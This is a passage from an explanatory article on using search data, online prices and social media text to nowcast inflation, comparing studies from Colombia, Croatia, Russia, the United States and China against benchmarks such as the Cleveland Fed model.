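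The next table, calculated from their results, shows RMSEs for monthly inflation relative to an autoregression with two lags. The last column uses the equal mixture of search weights and past accuracy. The nowcasts cover September 2005 to July 2012 for models with data since 2004, and January 2004 to July 2012 for those with data since 1973.

| Method | No searches | Searches as predictors | Searches as weights |
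|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares, data since 2004 | 1.13 | 1.24 | – |
| Average of regressions, data since 2004 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| One selected regression, data since 2004 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Average of regressions, data since 1973 | 0.92 | – | 0.92 |
| One selected regression, data since 1973 | 0.90 | – | 0.88 |

With the short dataset, using searches as weights reduced the error of the selected regression by 9 percent, from 0.98 to 0.89. Using them as ordinary predictors reduced it by 5 percent. These comparisons isolate the contribution of searches, because the method is otherwise the same.

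Most of the gain disappeared when the models could use data from 1973 onwards, with searches reducing the error by only about 2 percent. This suggests that searches had mainly made up for a lack of data about which indicators mattered. Oddly, search weights made no difference to the average of the regressions, which should also have improved if the weights favoured the right indicators.

One possible reason is that the weights depend on Google's arbitrary scale. When searches alone set the weights, the largest weight always goes to the regression that includes every indicator with an index above 50 and no others. That regression would almost always include an indicator with steadily popular search terms, but it would leave out a useful indicator in most months if its searches had once surged to 100 and usually stayed below 50. Koop and Onorante could have checked whether changes in searches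 mattered by replacing each index with its long-run average. If the forecast errors had stayed the same, the gain would have come from a fortunate fixed choice of indicators.

### How a random forest works

Ridge, lasso and spike-and-slab add up contributions proportional to the predictors, so they can't represent a threshold unless the researcher builds one in. A random forest can find thresholds by itself. It consists of many decision trees, each of which uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort past months into groups. At each step, the computer chooses the question that makes inflation as similar as possible within the resulting groups. The table shows an invented tree with two questions.

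| Was last month's inflation above 0.5%? | Did searches for "prices" rise by more than 10%? | Past months in the group | Their average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not asked | 110 | 0.3% |
| Yes | No | 50 | 0.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 0.9% |

To nowcast a new month, the forecaster answers the questions and uses the average of the matching group. In this tree, searches matter only when inflation is already high, which resembles the attention thresholds described earlier.

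A single tree overfits easily, since a few unusual months can change its questions. A random forest therefore grows each tree on a different random sample of months, drawn with replacement, so that a typical tree uses about 63 percent of them. It also restricts each question to a random selection of predictors. The nowcast is the average over all the trees. If each tree's nowcast has variance v and any two trees have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of B trees is

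ρv + (1 − ρ)v / B

With 500 trees and a correlation of 0.4 between their forecasts, the variance of the average forecast is about 0.40v, where v is the variance of a single tree's forecast. Adding more trees would hardly reduce it further, so the method makes the trees less alike by considering only random subsets of the predictors.

The main limitation of a random forest is that it can't predict inflation above the highest rate in its training data, whatever happens to searches, because each nowcast is an average of past inflation rates.

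### A random forest for Colombia

Roldán-Ferrín and Parra-Polania (2025), in *Enhancing Inflation Nowcasting with Online Search Data*, used a random forest at Colombia's central bank. They chose six search terms: "inflation", "prices", "gasoline", "interest rate", "exchange rate" and the bank's name. The other six predictors were two lags of monthly inflation, the money supply, an interbank interest rate, unemployment and an index of economic activity. They tuned the forest on data from 2006 to 2022, settling on 500 trees, and tested it against a seasonal ARIMA benchmark on the 24 months of 2023 and 2024.

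| Forecast of Colombian monthly inflation, 2023–24 | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.95 |
| Ridge | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 0.63 |
| Median of the central bank's survey of analysts | 0.52 |

The random forest was significantly more accurate than the benchmark, lasso and ridge. The analysts' errors were 17 percent smaller than the forest's, but this difference wasn't statistically significant over 24 months.

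Lasso, ridge and the random forest all used the same twelve predictors, so the drop from 0.95 to 0.63 comes from the method. Roldán-Ferrín and Parra-Polania don't report results for a random forest without the six search terms, so we can't tell whether those terms helped, or by how much.

They do report how important each predictor was to the forest, measured by how much the error in the training data increased when they shuffled that predictor's values between months. Last month's inflation was the most important, followed by searches for "prices". Searches for "inflation" ranked above unemployment and the interest rate. The forest clearly used the searches, but a forest grown without them could be just as accurate if another predictor contains much the same information.

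The benchmark may also have been too easy to beat. Statistical tests indicated that monthly inflation had a stable average, but the chosen ARIMA model predicts the change in inflation from the previous month. If monthly inflation only fluctuated randomly around a constant, such a model without its seasonal terms would forecast inflation as the average of the last two months. Its RMSE would be 22 percent higher than that of a model that always predicted the long-run average.

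The study also does not test the main advantage of search data, because it predicts each month's inflation from the previous month's searches. Roldán-Ferrín and Parra-Polania chose this lag to have the forecast ready in the first two days of the month, about two weeks before the analysts' survey. However, the random forest also uses the previous month's inflation, which Colombia's statistics office usually publishes several days later, so the real lead over the analysts is shorter.

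### The same model with and without searches

*Inflation in Croatia* (Čorak and Brusan, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It forecasts monthly inflation three, six and nine months ahead with several methods, each run with different sets of predictors. One set has four "unconventional" variables. Two are searches made in Germany, for "Inflation" and for "Urlaub in Kroatien" ("holiday in Croatia"), since German tourists are important to the Croatian economy. The other two are consumer confidence and an index of uncertainty about economic policy.

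The table shows each method's RMSE with these four variables divided by its RMSE without them, over the full test period. LightGBM is a form of gradient boosting, which fits each new decision tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

| Method | Added to past inflation: 3, 6 and 9 months ahead | Added to past inflation and economic indicators: 3, 6 and 9 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1.09, 1.32, 1.45 | 0.97, 1.07, 1.16 |
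| Lasso | 1.05, 1.09, 1.01 | 1.02, 1.00, 0.97 |
| Elastic net | 1.07, 1.11, 1.03 | 1.01, 1.02, 0.98 |
| Random forest | 1.00, 1.01, 1.05 | – |
| LightGBM | 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 | 1.00, 0.94, 1.03 |

The table leaves out one set of random forest results because the published errors are identical to another method's at every horizon, which is probably a copying mistake.

The four variables usually made the shrinkage methods less accurate. Only LightGBM was consistently more accurate with them, and only when compared with using past inflation alone. Over the full period, a seasonal ARIMA model without these variables had smaller errors than every other method at all three horizons.

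Before March 2020, the four variables reduced ridge's errors by 1 to 3 percent. From then on, they increased its errors by 10 percent in forecasts three months ahead and by 52 percent in forecasts nine months ahead. A likely cause is that lockdowns pushed holiday searches and policy uncertainty far outside their usual range. If ridge gives a variable a coefficient of 0.02 percentage points per standard deviation, the variable moves the forecast by no more than about 0.04 points in normal months, but by 0.2 points when it falls ten standard deviations below average. A tree avoids this problem because it treats all values beyond its last threshold alike.

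This still isn't a clean test of whether searches help nowcast inflation, because two of the four variables aren't searches and the shortest horizon is three months. *Inflation in Croatia* also acknowledges that it relies on a single download of each search series, so sampling noise may have hidden a small gain.

*Incorporating Google Trends as Big Data for Enhanced Inflation Forecasting* (Beisenbek, 2024), a master's thesis on Kazakhstan, compares models that differ only in whether they include search terms. Adding searches for "inflation", "GDP" and "exchange rate" to four economic indicators gave a relative RMSE of 0.65 for a random forest and 0.48 for gradient boosting. These gains are suspiciously large. The thesis doesn't explain how it separated the test months from the training months, and the size of the errors implies that the target was annual inflation. If the test months were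 scattered among the training months, the models could have learned nearly the right answer from the months on either side.

Two other recent studies include searches in a model without establishing how much they add to it. *Forecasting in small open emerging economies* (Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri, 2025) used more than 450 predictors for Thailand, including searches for "egg price", "rent price" and "boxed meal price". Its horseshoe regression gives coefficient j a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²τ²λⱼ². A small τ shrinks all the coefficients towards zero, while a large λⱼ reduces the shrinkage of coefficient j. Searches about food and housing became more important as the horizon lengthened to a year. At short horizons, models that summarise the predictors in a few components were more accurate. As in Colombia, a predictor's importance doesn't measure how much accuracy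 the model would lose without it.

For Turkey, *Inflation Nowcasting with Google Search Data and Market Expectations* (2026) combines the central bank's survey of market participants with searches for "zam", an everyday word for a price increase. The combined model's errors were 33 percent smaller than the survey's. Part of this gain could come from correcting systematic errors in the survey, which the model might do without search data. Searches for "zam" were more strongly correlated with monthly inflation (0.75) than searches for "inflation" (0.61).

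In *Nowcasting and Forecasting Russian Regional CPI*, Fantazzini and Kurbatskii also compare nowcasts with and without search data, but they use autoregressive models for that comparison instead of shrinkage.

### What shrinkage can repair

Shrinkage and selection largely solve the problem of having too many coefficients. France and Shi's model with 100 separate brand names used neither and gave absurd nowcasts. Niesert and colleagues' US model had even more search series, and most of its Google Correlate terms were spurious, yet its errors were at most 1.5 percent larger than the benchmark's. Koop and Onorante's results show the same benefit on a smaller scale, as adding searches as predictors increased the error of ordinary least squares by 10 percent but reduced the error of the regression with variable selection.

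Shrinkage can't identify a correlation that is about to break down, because it weights keywords by how well they fitted past inflation. In an ordinary regression on 104 months, a keyword with a correlation of 0.63 has a t-statistic of about 8, and a penalty strong enough to remove it would also remove almost every genuine predictor. The forecaster needs other evidence, such as an economic reason for the link or a test in another country.

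Shrinkage also cannot add information that the searches don't contain. If searches don't improve on predictions of this month's inflation based on past inflation, the best penalty sets their coefficients to zero and the nowcast equals the benchmark's. Many of the ratios close to 1 in the five-country test may therefore mean that the method worked as intended.

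## Search data compared with surveys, official indicators and price records

Most of the tests so far compare search data with forecasts based on past inflation. Forecasters also have surveys of expected inflation, daily oil prices, weekly gasoline prices and, in some countries, records of shop prices. Search data helps them only if it adds information that these sources lack.

### A Google index and 37 other measures

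Guzmán (2011) built an index from Google searches for "inflation" and compared it with 37 other measures of expected inflation in the United States. Thirty-six were surveys, and the other was the difference in yield between ordinary US government bonds and bonds whose payments rise with the CPI. If ordinary bonds yield 4 percent and inflation-protected ones 1.5 percent, investors seem to expect inflation of about 2.5 percent.

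The search index had the smallest out-of-sample errors of all the measures. Guzmán ran Granger causality tests, which check whether adding past searches improves predictions based on past inflation alone. In these tests, searches led inflation by 12 months.

This ranking comes from a short and unusual period. Google Trends data begin in 2004 and the study appeared in 2011, so it had at most about seven years of searches, enough for six separate tests of a 12-month lead. Those years included the financial crisis, when American inflation fell from an annual rate of 6 percent in the third quarter of 2008 to −9 percent in the fourth. A measure could rank first just by predicting that one swing well. Investors also sold inflation-protected bonds to raise cash in late 2008, which put the bond measure at a disadvantage by making expected inflation look much too low.

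Many of the survey results were older than the search data. The Livingston Survey of economists comes out twice a year and the Survey of Professional Forecasters once a quarter. Guzmán found that measures published more often tended to be more accurate, so part of the search index's advantage may come from being up to date.

Later work doesn't support a lead of a full year. In Russia, Karpeko's search index also forecast better than a household survey at short horizons, but Karpeko found no significant effects after about four months. Guzmán's comparison covers only measures of expected inflation, so it doesn't show whether searches add any information beyond fuel prices or other economic data.

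### Russian regions, with and without searches

Fantazzini and Kurbatskii addressed that question directly in their 2026 study of regional CPIs in Russia. To nowcast inflation, they compared random walks, ARIMA models and autoregressive distributed lag (ARDL) models, with and without Google Trends data. An ARDL model predicts inflation from past inflation and from current and past values of other variables. The regression in the first section of this article is a simple example, with searches as the only other variable.

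ARDL models with macroeconomic data were consistently more accurate than the simpler models. Google Trends data also improved the nowcasts, but only slightly, so macroeconomic data is the better choice for a forecaster to collect first.

For forecasts of later months, Fantazzini and Kurbatskii compared ten methods. The most accurate was a vector autoregression with comprehensive macroeconomic data and a form of lasso called HLag. With 20 series and 12 lags, such a model needs 20 × 20 × 12 = 4,800 coefficients. HLag drops the oldest lags first, which suits economic data because recent months usually matter most. The model did better than dynamic factor models, and a further check with random forests confirmed its advantage.

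Search data made almost no difference to these forecasts on average, although it had significant predictive power until early 2022 and lost most of it afterwards. Fantazzini and Kurbatskii link the change to the "geopolitical shift" of that time, when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

One way the invasion could have weakened the relation is by changing why people searched. Someone who looked up the dollar in March 2022 may have wanted to know whether they could still withdraw dollars from the bank, which has little to do with next month's prices. Karpeko's finding that the timing of the relation changed after the invasion fits this explanation.

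Alternatively, the problem may be specific to Google's data. Shcherbakov preferred Yandex partly because it is popular in Russia. Karpeko's Yandex index still did better than an autoregression one month ahead in 2023–24, well after the break, although some of that gain may come from the model's other variables.

The official figures may also have changed. Plastun (2024) found that official Russian inflation and a price measure for everyday consumer goods moved together in 2019–21 but in opposite directions in 2022–24. Plastun was testing whether Russia had falsified its statistics, but the result doesn't prove this because everyday goods are only part of the CPI basket. If official inflation did diverge from the prices people pay, searches about those prices would predict it less well.

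### Nowcasts from fuel prices

The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's model is a demanding standard for American search data. Knotek and Zaman (2024), in *Nowcasting Inflation*, describe how it works with only ten data series. It assumes that food prices and core prices (everything except food and energy) will rise at their average monthly rate over the past year. It estimates gasoline inflation from weekly pump prices and daily oil prices, then combines the three parts in a regression:

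πₜ = a + c₁ × coreₜ + c₂ × foodₜ + c₃ × gasolineₜ

The coefficients come from the previous 24 months, so they can adjust when the economy changes.

Suppose gasoline averaged $3.00 a gallon last month, and this month's four weekly prices are $3.00, $3.10, $3.30 and $3.40. The average is $3.20, an increase of 6.7 percent. If gasoline usually rises by 2 percent at this time of year, the seasonally adjusted increase is about 4.7 percent. Suppose also that core inflation is 0.25 percent, food inflation is 0.2 percent, a = 0, and the coefficients are 0.8 for core, 0.14 for food and 0.03 for gasoline. The nowcast is then 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.37 percent. Gasoline accounts for more than a third of the estimate, even though it has the smallest coefficient.

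Knotek and Zaman's earlier *Nowcasting US Headline and Core Inflation* tested the model on the period from September 2000 to June 2015, using only data available at the time. The table shows RMSEs, in percentage points, for monthly CPI inflation. The MIDAS models use the same fuel prices, and the factor model uses 24 monthly, weekly and daily series.

| Date of nowcast | Cleveland Fed model | Random walk | MIDAS | Factor model |
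|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the month begins | 0.294 | 0.480 | 0.303 | 0.305 |
| Day 8 | 0.194 | 0.480 | 0.296 | 0.265 |
| Day 15 | 0.159 | 0.366 | 0.258 | 0.264 |
| Day 22 | 0.139 | 0.366 | 0.261 | 0.268 |
| Last day of the month | 0.133 | 0.366 | 0.250 | 0.273 |

The model's error falls by more than half during the month, mostly because of gasoline prices. By the last day, its RMSE relative to the random walk is 0.36, and it correctly predicts whether inflation will rise or fall in 92 percent of months. The search studies reported far smaller gains for the United States. Koop and Onorante's best result was 0.88 relative to an autoregression, and Niesert and colleagues found no gain. The benchmarks and periods differ, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

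The fuel data also showed the collapse in prices in late 2008. The model estimated an annual inflation rate of −7 percent by the middle of the fourth quarter and −9 percent by the end of the quarter, which matched the official figure. Models based only on past quarterly inflation were off by about 15 percentage points.

The model's nowcasts of core inflation improve much less during the month, with RMSE falling only from 0.089 to 0.087 percentage points. Search data could help most here because the model has no information about current core prices, but the possible gain is limited. Core items make up about 80 percent of the basket, so if errors for core prices are unrelated to the other errors, a perfect nowcast of core inflation would reduce the end-of-month error for the whole CPI from 0.133 to about 0.113 percentage points.

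### Professional forecasters

Surveys of professional forecasters are another strong benchmark, because forecasters can take account of events that a model ignores, such as a new tax. Knotek and Zaman compared the Cleveland Fed model with the Blue Chip survey of about 50 business economists. The table shows the model's RMSE for quarterly CPI inflation divided by the survey's.

| Date of survey | 1999–2022 | 2020–22 |
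|---|---|---|
| First month of the quarter | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Second month | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Third month | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Month after the quarter | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The model was more accurate at every date. Its errors were also about a quarter smaller than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both over the whole period and since 2020. The second column covers only 12 quarters, but Knotek and Zaman had published the model before those quarters began, so they couldn't have designed it to fit the pandemic. The Cleveland Fed (2023) notes, however, that the professional forecasters did better at the end of 2022, when inflation began to ease.

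This makes a comparison with analysts, like the Colombian one by Roldán-Ferrín and Parra-Polania, more informative than one with a random walk.

The Cleveland Fed still updates its *Inflation Nowcasting* page every business day, and its recent estimates show the effect of energy prices. On 1 April 2026, the latest official annual inflation rate was 2.4 percent, for February. The model estimated 3.25 percent for March and 3.71 percent for April. According to Kitco's *Cleveland Fed data shows war impacting headline inflation data* (2026), war had pushed up energy prices. The core estimates hardly moved, at 2.6 and 2.56 percent.

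Professional inflation forecasts have recently been too low. American consumer prices rose 0.4 percent in October 2026, compared with a consensus forecast of 0.3 percent, as Chinn (2026) reports in *CPI Upside Surprise*. It was the third month in a row that inflation was higher than expected, McBride (2026) notes in *Economic Weekly November 13, 2026*. These misses may be small, because a forecast of 0.34 percent and an actual rise of 0.36 percent would also be rounded to 0.3 and 0.4. Forecasters were already watching the petroleum prices that drove much of the recent increase, so another indicator of interest in gasoline would probably not have helped them.

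### Supermarket scanners and online shops

Fuel prices are a poor guide to the price of bread or shampoo. In Germany, a 2023 Bundesbank study by Beck and colleagues used millions of records of purchases that households scanned. According to Knotek and Zaman, Beck and colleagues turned these records into 180 weekly price indices, used a form of lasso to nowcast six main components of the CPI, and combined the components using official weights. The scanner data significantly improved nowcasts of both the components and overall inflation.

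A scanner record gives a product's price, which a search for the product does not, and the official weights show how much of the average household's spending goes to that product.

Prices on shops' websites are easier to collect. The Billion Prices Project, led by Cavallo and Rigobon (2016), gathered them automatically, and the company PriceStats now publishes the resulting indices. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) describes daily data with a three-day delay. Cavallo argues that these data are most useful at turning points, when models based on past inflation tend to fail.

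*Forecasting inflation with online prices* (Aparicio and Bertolotto, 2020) tested online price indices in ten advanced economies, including the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. The indices showed changes in official inflation trends more than a month ahead. Forecasts made with them one month ahead were more accurate than Bloomberg's surveys of forecasters, even though the forecasters only had to predict the current month.

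Part of this lead is arithmetic, since much of a price rise late in January shows up only in February's inflation. Prices recorded on 31 January already include the rise. A surge in searches could show that something had happened, but not how much of the increase had yet to appear in the inflation figures.

Even online prices don't always add information beyond fuel prices. Aparicio and Bertolotto found large and significant gains in accuracy for quarterly American inflation. For the current month, however, Knotek and Zaman note no statistically significant difference between models with online prices and those with ordinary fuel prices. They also report that a random forest with 150 data series was only about as accurate as the Cleveland Fed model. Search data would therefore have to improve accuracy where much more direct information has not consistently done so.

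Online prices may help more when spending and prices change suddenly. In Poland, Macias and colleagues used them to nowcast food inflation, and their model became more accurate relative to its benchmark during 2020, according to SUERF's *What micro price data teach us about the inflation process*. In Switzerland, Alvarez and Lein combined online prices with daily debit card data so that the weights could change with what people were buying.

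### Posts that mention a direction

Social media posts fall between searches and price records. A post doesn't give a reliable price, but its author may say that something has become expensive or cheap. *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series* uses such statements to predict the Chinese CPI.

Fan and colleagues collected 119.8 million Weibo posts from 2019 to 2023 that contained at least one of 25 keywords, such as "price", "rent" and "expensive". They had ChatGPT label a sample of 20,000 posts to train three smaller BERT models. The first removed advertisements, the second found posts about inflation, and the third scored each remaining post from 0 to 1 for how much inflation it conveyed. Only 5.79 million posts, or 4.8 percent, remained after filtering. If searches for words like "price" are similarly mixed, most of them have little to do with inflation, and a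 search index cannot remove them.

The average daily score then enters a model alongside the monthly CPI. The text index doesn't have to match official inflation as long as the errors in the text model and the CPI model are correlated, because an unexpected change in one then gives information about the other.

Fan and colleagues fitted the model to data up to September 2022 and tested it on the following 15 months. The model tracked the CPI more closely than an autoregression did, with or without unemployment added, and gave narrower prediction intervals. The intervals were meant to contain the actual figure 95 percent of the time, but 15 months are too few to check this. Intervals that were right only 90 percent of the time would still contain all 15 figures about one time in five.

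The two benchmarks also lack current price data. China's inflation often depends on the price of pork, so a fairer test would include wholesale pork prices. The version of ChatGPT that labelled the posts dates from April 2024, after the test period, so training data about price changes in 2022 and 2023 could have influenced the labels.

### The surge that forecasters missed

The American inflation surge of 2021 was a chance to see whether search data contained information that other forecasts had missed. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares inflation forecasts for that year with the actual monthly rates, which averaged 6.93 percent annualized.

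| Source | Average of its forecasts during 2021 |
|---|---|
| Cleveland Fed | 4.49% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 3.89% |
| Federal Reserve policymakers | 3.83% |
| Blue Chip survey | 3.37% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 2.65% |

The table's order is only a rough guide because the policymakers were forecasting a different price index and the sources updated their forecasts at different times. The table also covers forecasts for the whole year, not nowcasts of single months. The Cleveland Fed's figure rose from 1.51 percent in January to 6.94 percent in December as official data came in. Fuel prices can reveal the current month's inflation, but nobody could have used them in January to predict that supply shortages would push up prices all year.

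Searches for "inflation" gave no early warning either. They stayed flat from January to April, while annualized monthly inflation rose from 2.9 to 7.5 percent, and they jumped only after the CPI release in May. The attention thresholds described earlier would predict this delay, since annual inflation passed the estimated American threshold only in April. But Marcellino and Stevanovic found that searches improved every model they tested after 2020. Both results can be true if searches became useful once people had noticed the surge.

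Some households noticed rising inflation earlier than others. In a Federal Reserve survey from February 2021, the median respondent over 60 expected inflation of 4 percent over the next year, compared with 3 percent for those under 40. Stevanović attributes the difference to older people's memories of inflation in the 1970s. A search index can't separate the two groups, so an early sign of inflation in older people's searches could be hidden by everyone else's.

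Stevanović's remedy was to give more weight to the 1970s instead of adding new data. Correcting a simple model for its forecast errors in 1978–79 raised its forecast for 2021 to 6.83 percent, close to the actual 6.93. The choice of the 1970s benefits from hindsight, although Stevanović points out that supply problems and rising commodity prices were already visible in December 2020. Search data begin in 2004, so they can't be used for the same comparison.

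### Why searches add little to a price record

A search nowcast can be less accurate than a price-based one and still be useful, provided that the two make different mistakes. Suppose their errors average zero, with standard deviations σ₁ for the price-based nowcast and σ₂ for the search nowcast, and a correlation of ρ. The combination with the smallest expected squared error gives searches a weight of

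w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If the price-based nowcast has a typical error of 0.13 percentage points, the search nowcast has one of 0.30, and the errors are uncorrelated, the best weighted average gives the search nowcast a weight of 16 percent. Its typical error is 0.119 percentage points, 8 percent lower than that of the price-based nowcast alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the improvement is only about 3 percent. There is no improvement when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which is 0.43 here.

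The errors are likely to be correlated, because both nowcasts can miss the same price changes. An unexpected rise in rents, for example, doesn't show up in gasoline prices and may not prompt many searches. Searches also tend to follow the prices that the other nowcast already includes. If people search for "gas prices" because they have seen the sign at a filling station, the posted price is more useful to the forecaster than the searches. These are plausible reasons why Fantazzini and Kurbatskii found a positive but limited gain.

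### Where searches could still help

The case for searches is stronger where price records are scarce. The Cleveland Fed relies on a weekly survey of about 800 filling stations, and many countries have nothing similar. Fuel prices also provide little new information where the government fixes them. Online prices cover less of what people buy if most shopping takes place at street markets. Seabold and Coppola chose to study Central America partly because of such gaps, although their results were mixed. Poor countries that lack good price records may also have fewer internet users, which makes their search data noisier and less representative.

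Search data are harder to use where official statistics are distrusted. If a government understates inflation, a search model fitted to its figures will learn to predict the understated rate. The forecaster could fit the model to earlier years, when the figures were reliable, but would then have to assume that people's search habits had stayed the same, which the Russian break shows is risky. Online prices avoid this problem because a researcher can calculate an inflation rate from them without using the official one. In Argentina after 2007, they showed inflation far above the government's figures.

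Searches could be more useful as a warning that the official inflation rate and people's experience are diverging. If searches for "price increase" surge for several months while official inflation stays flat, a statistical office or an outside economist has a reason to collect some prices and check the official rate.

In countries with good price data, searches are most promising for nowcasting core inflation, for which the Cleveland Fed model has no current information. A forecaster could add a small search index to the model's 12-month average and see whether the nowcasts improve. The Norwegian results are discouraging, since searches did not help with services, which make up much of core inflation. But the test would take little work, and there is more left for searches to explain in core inflation than in gasoline prices.
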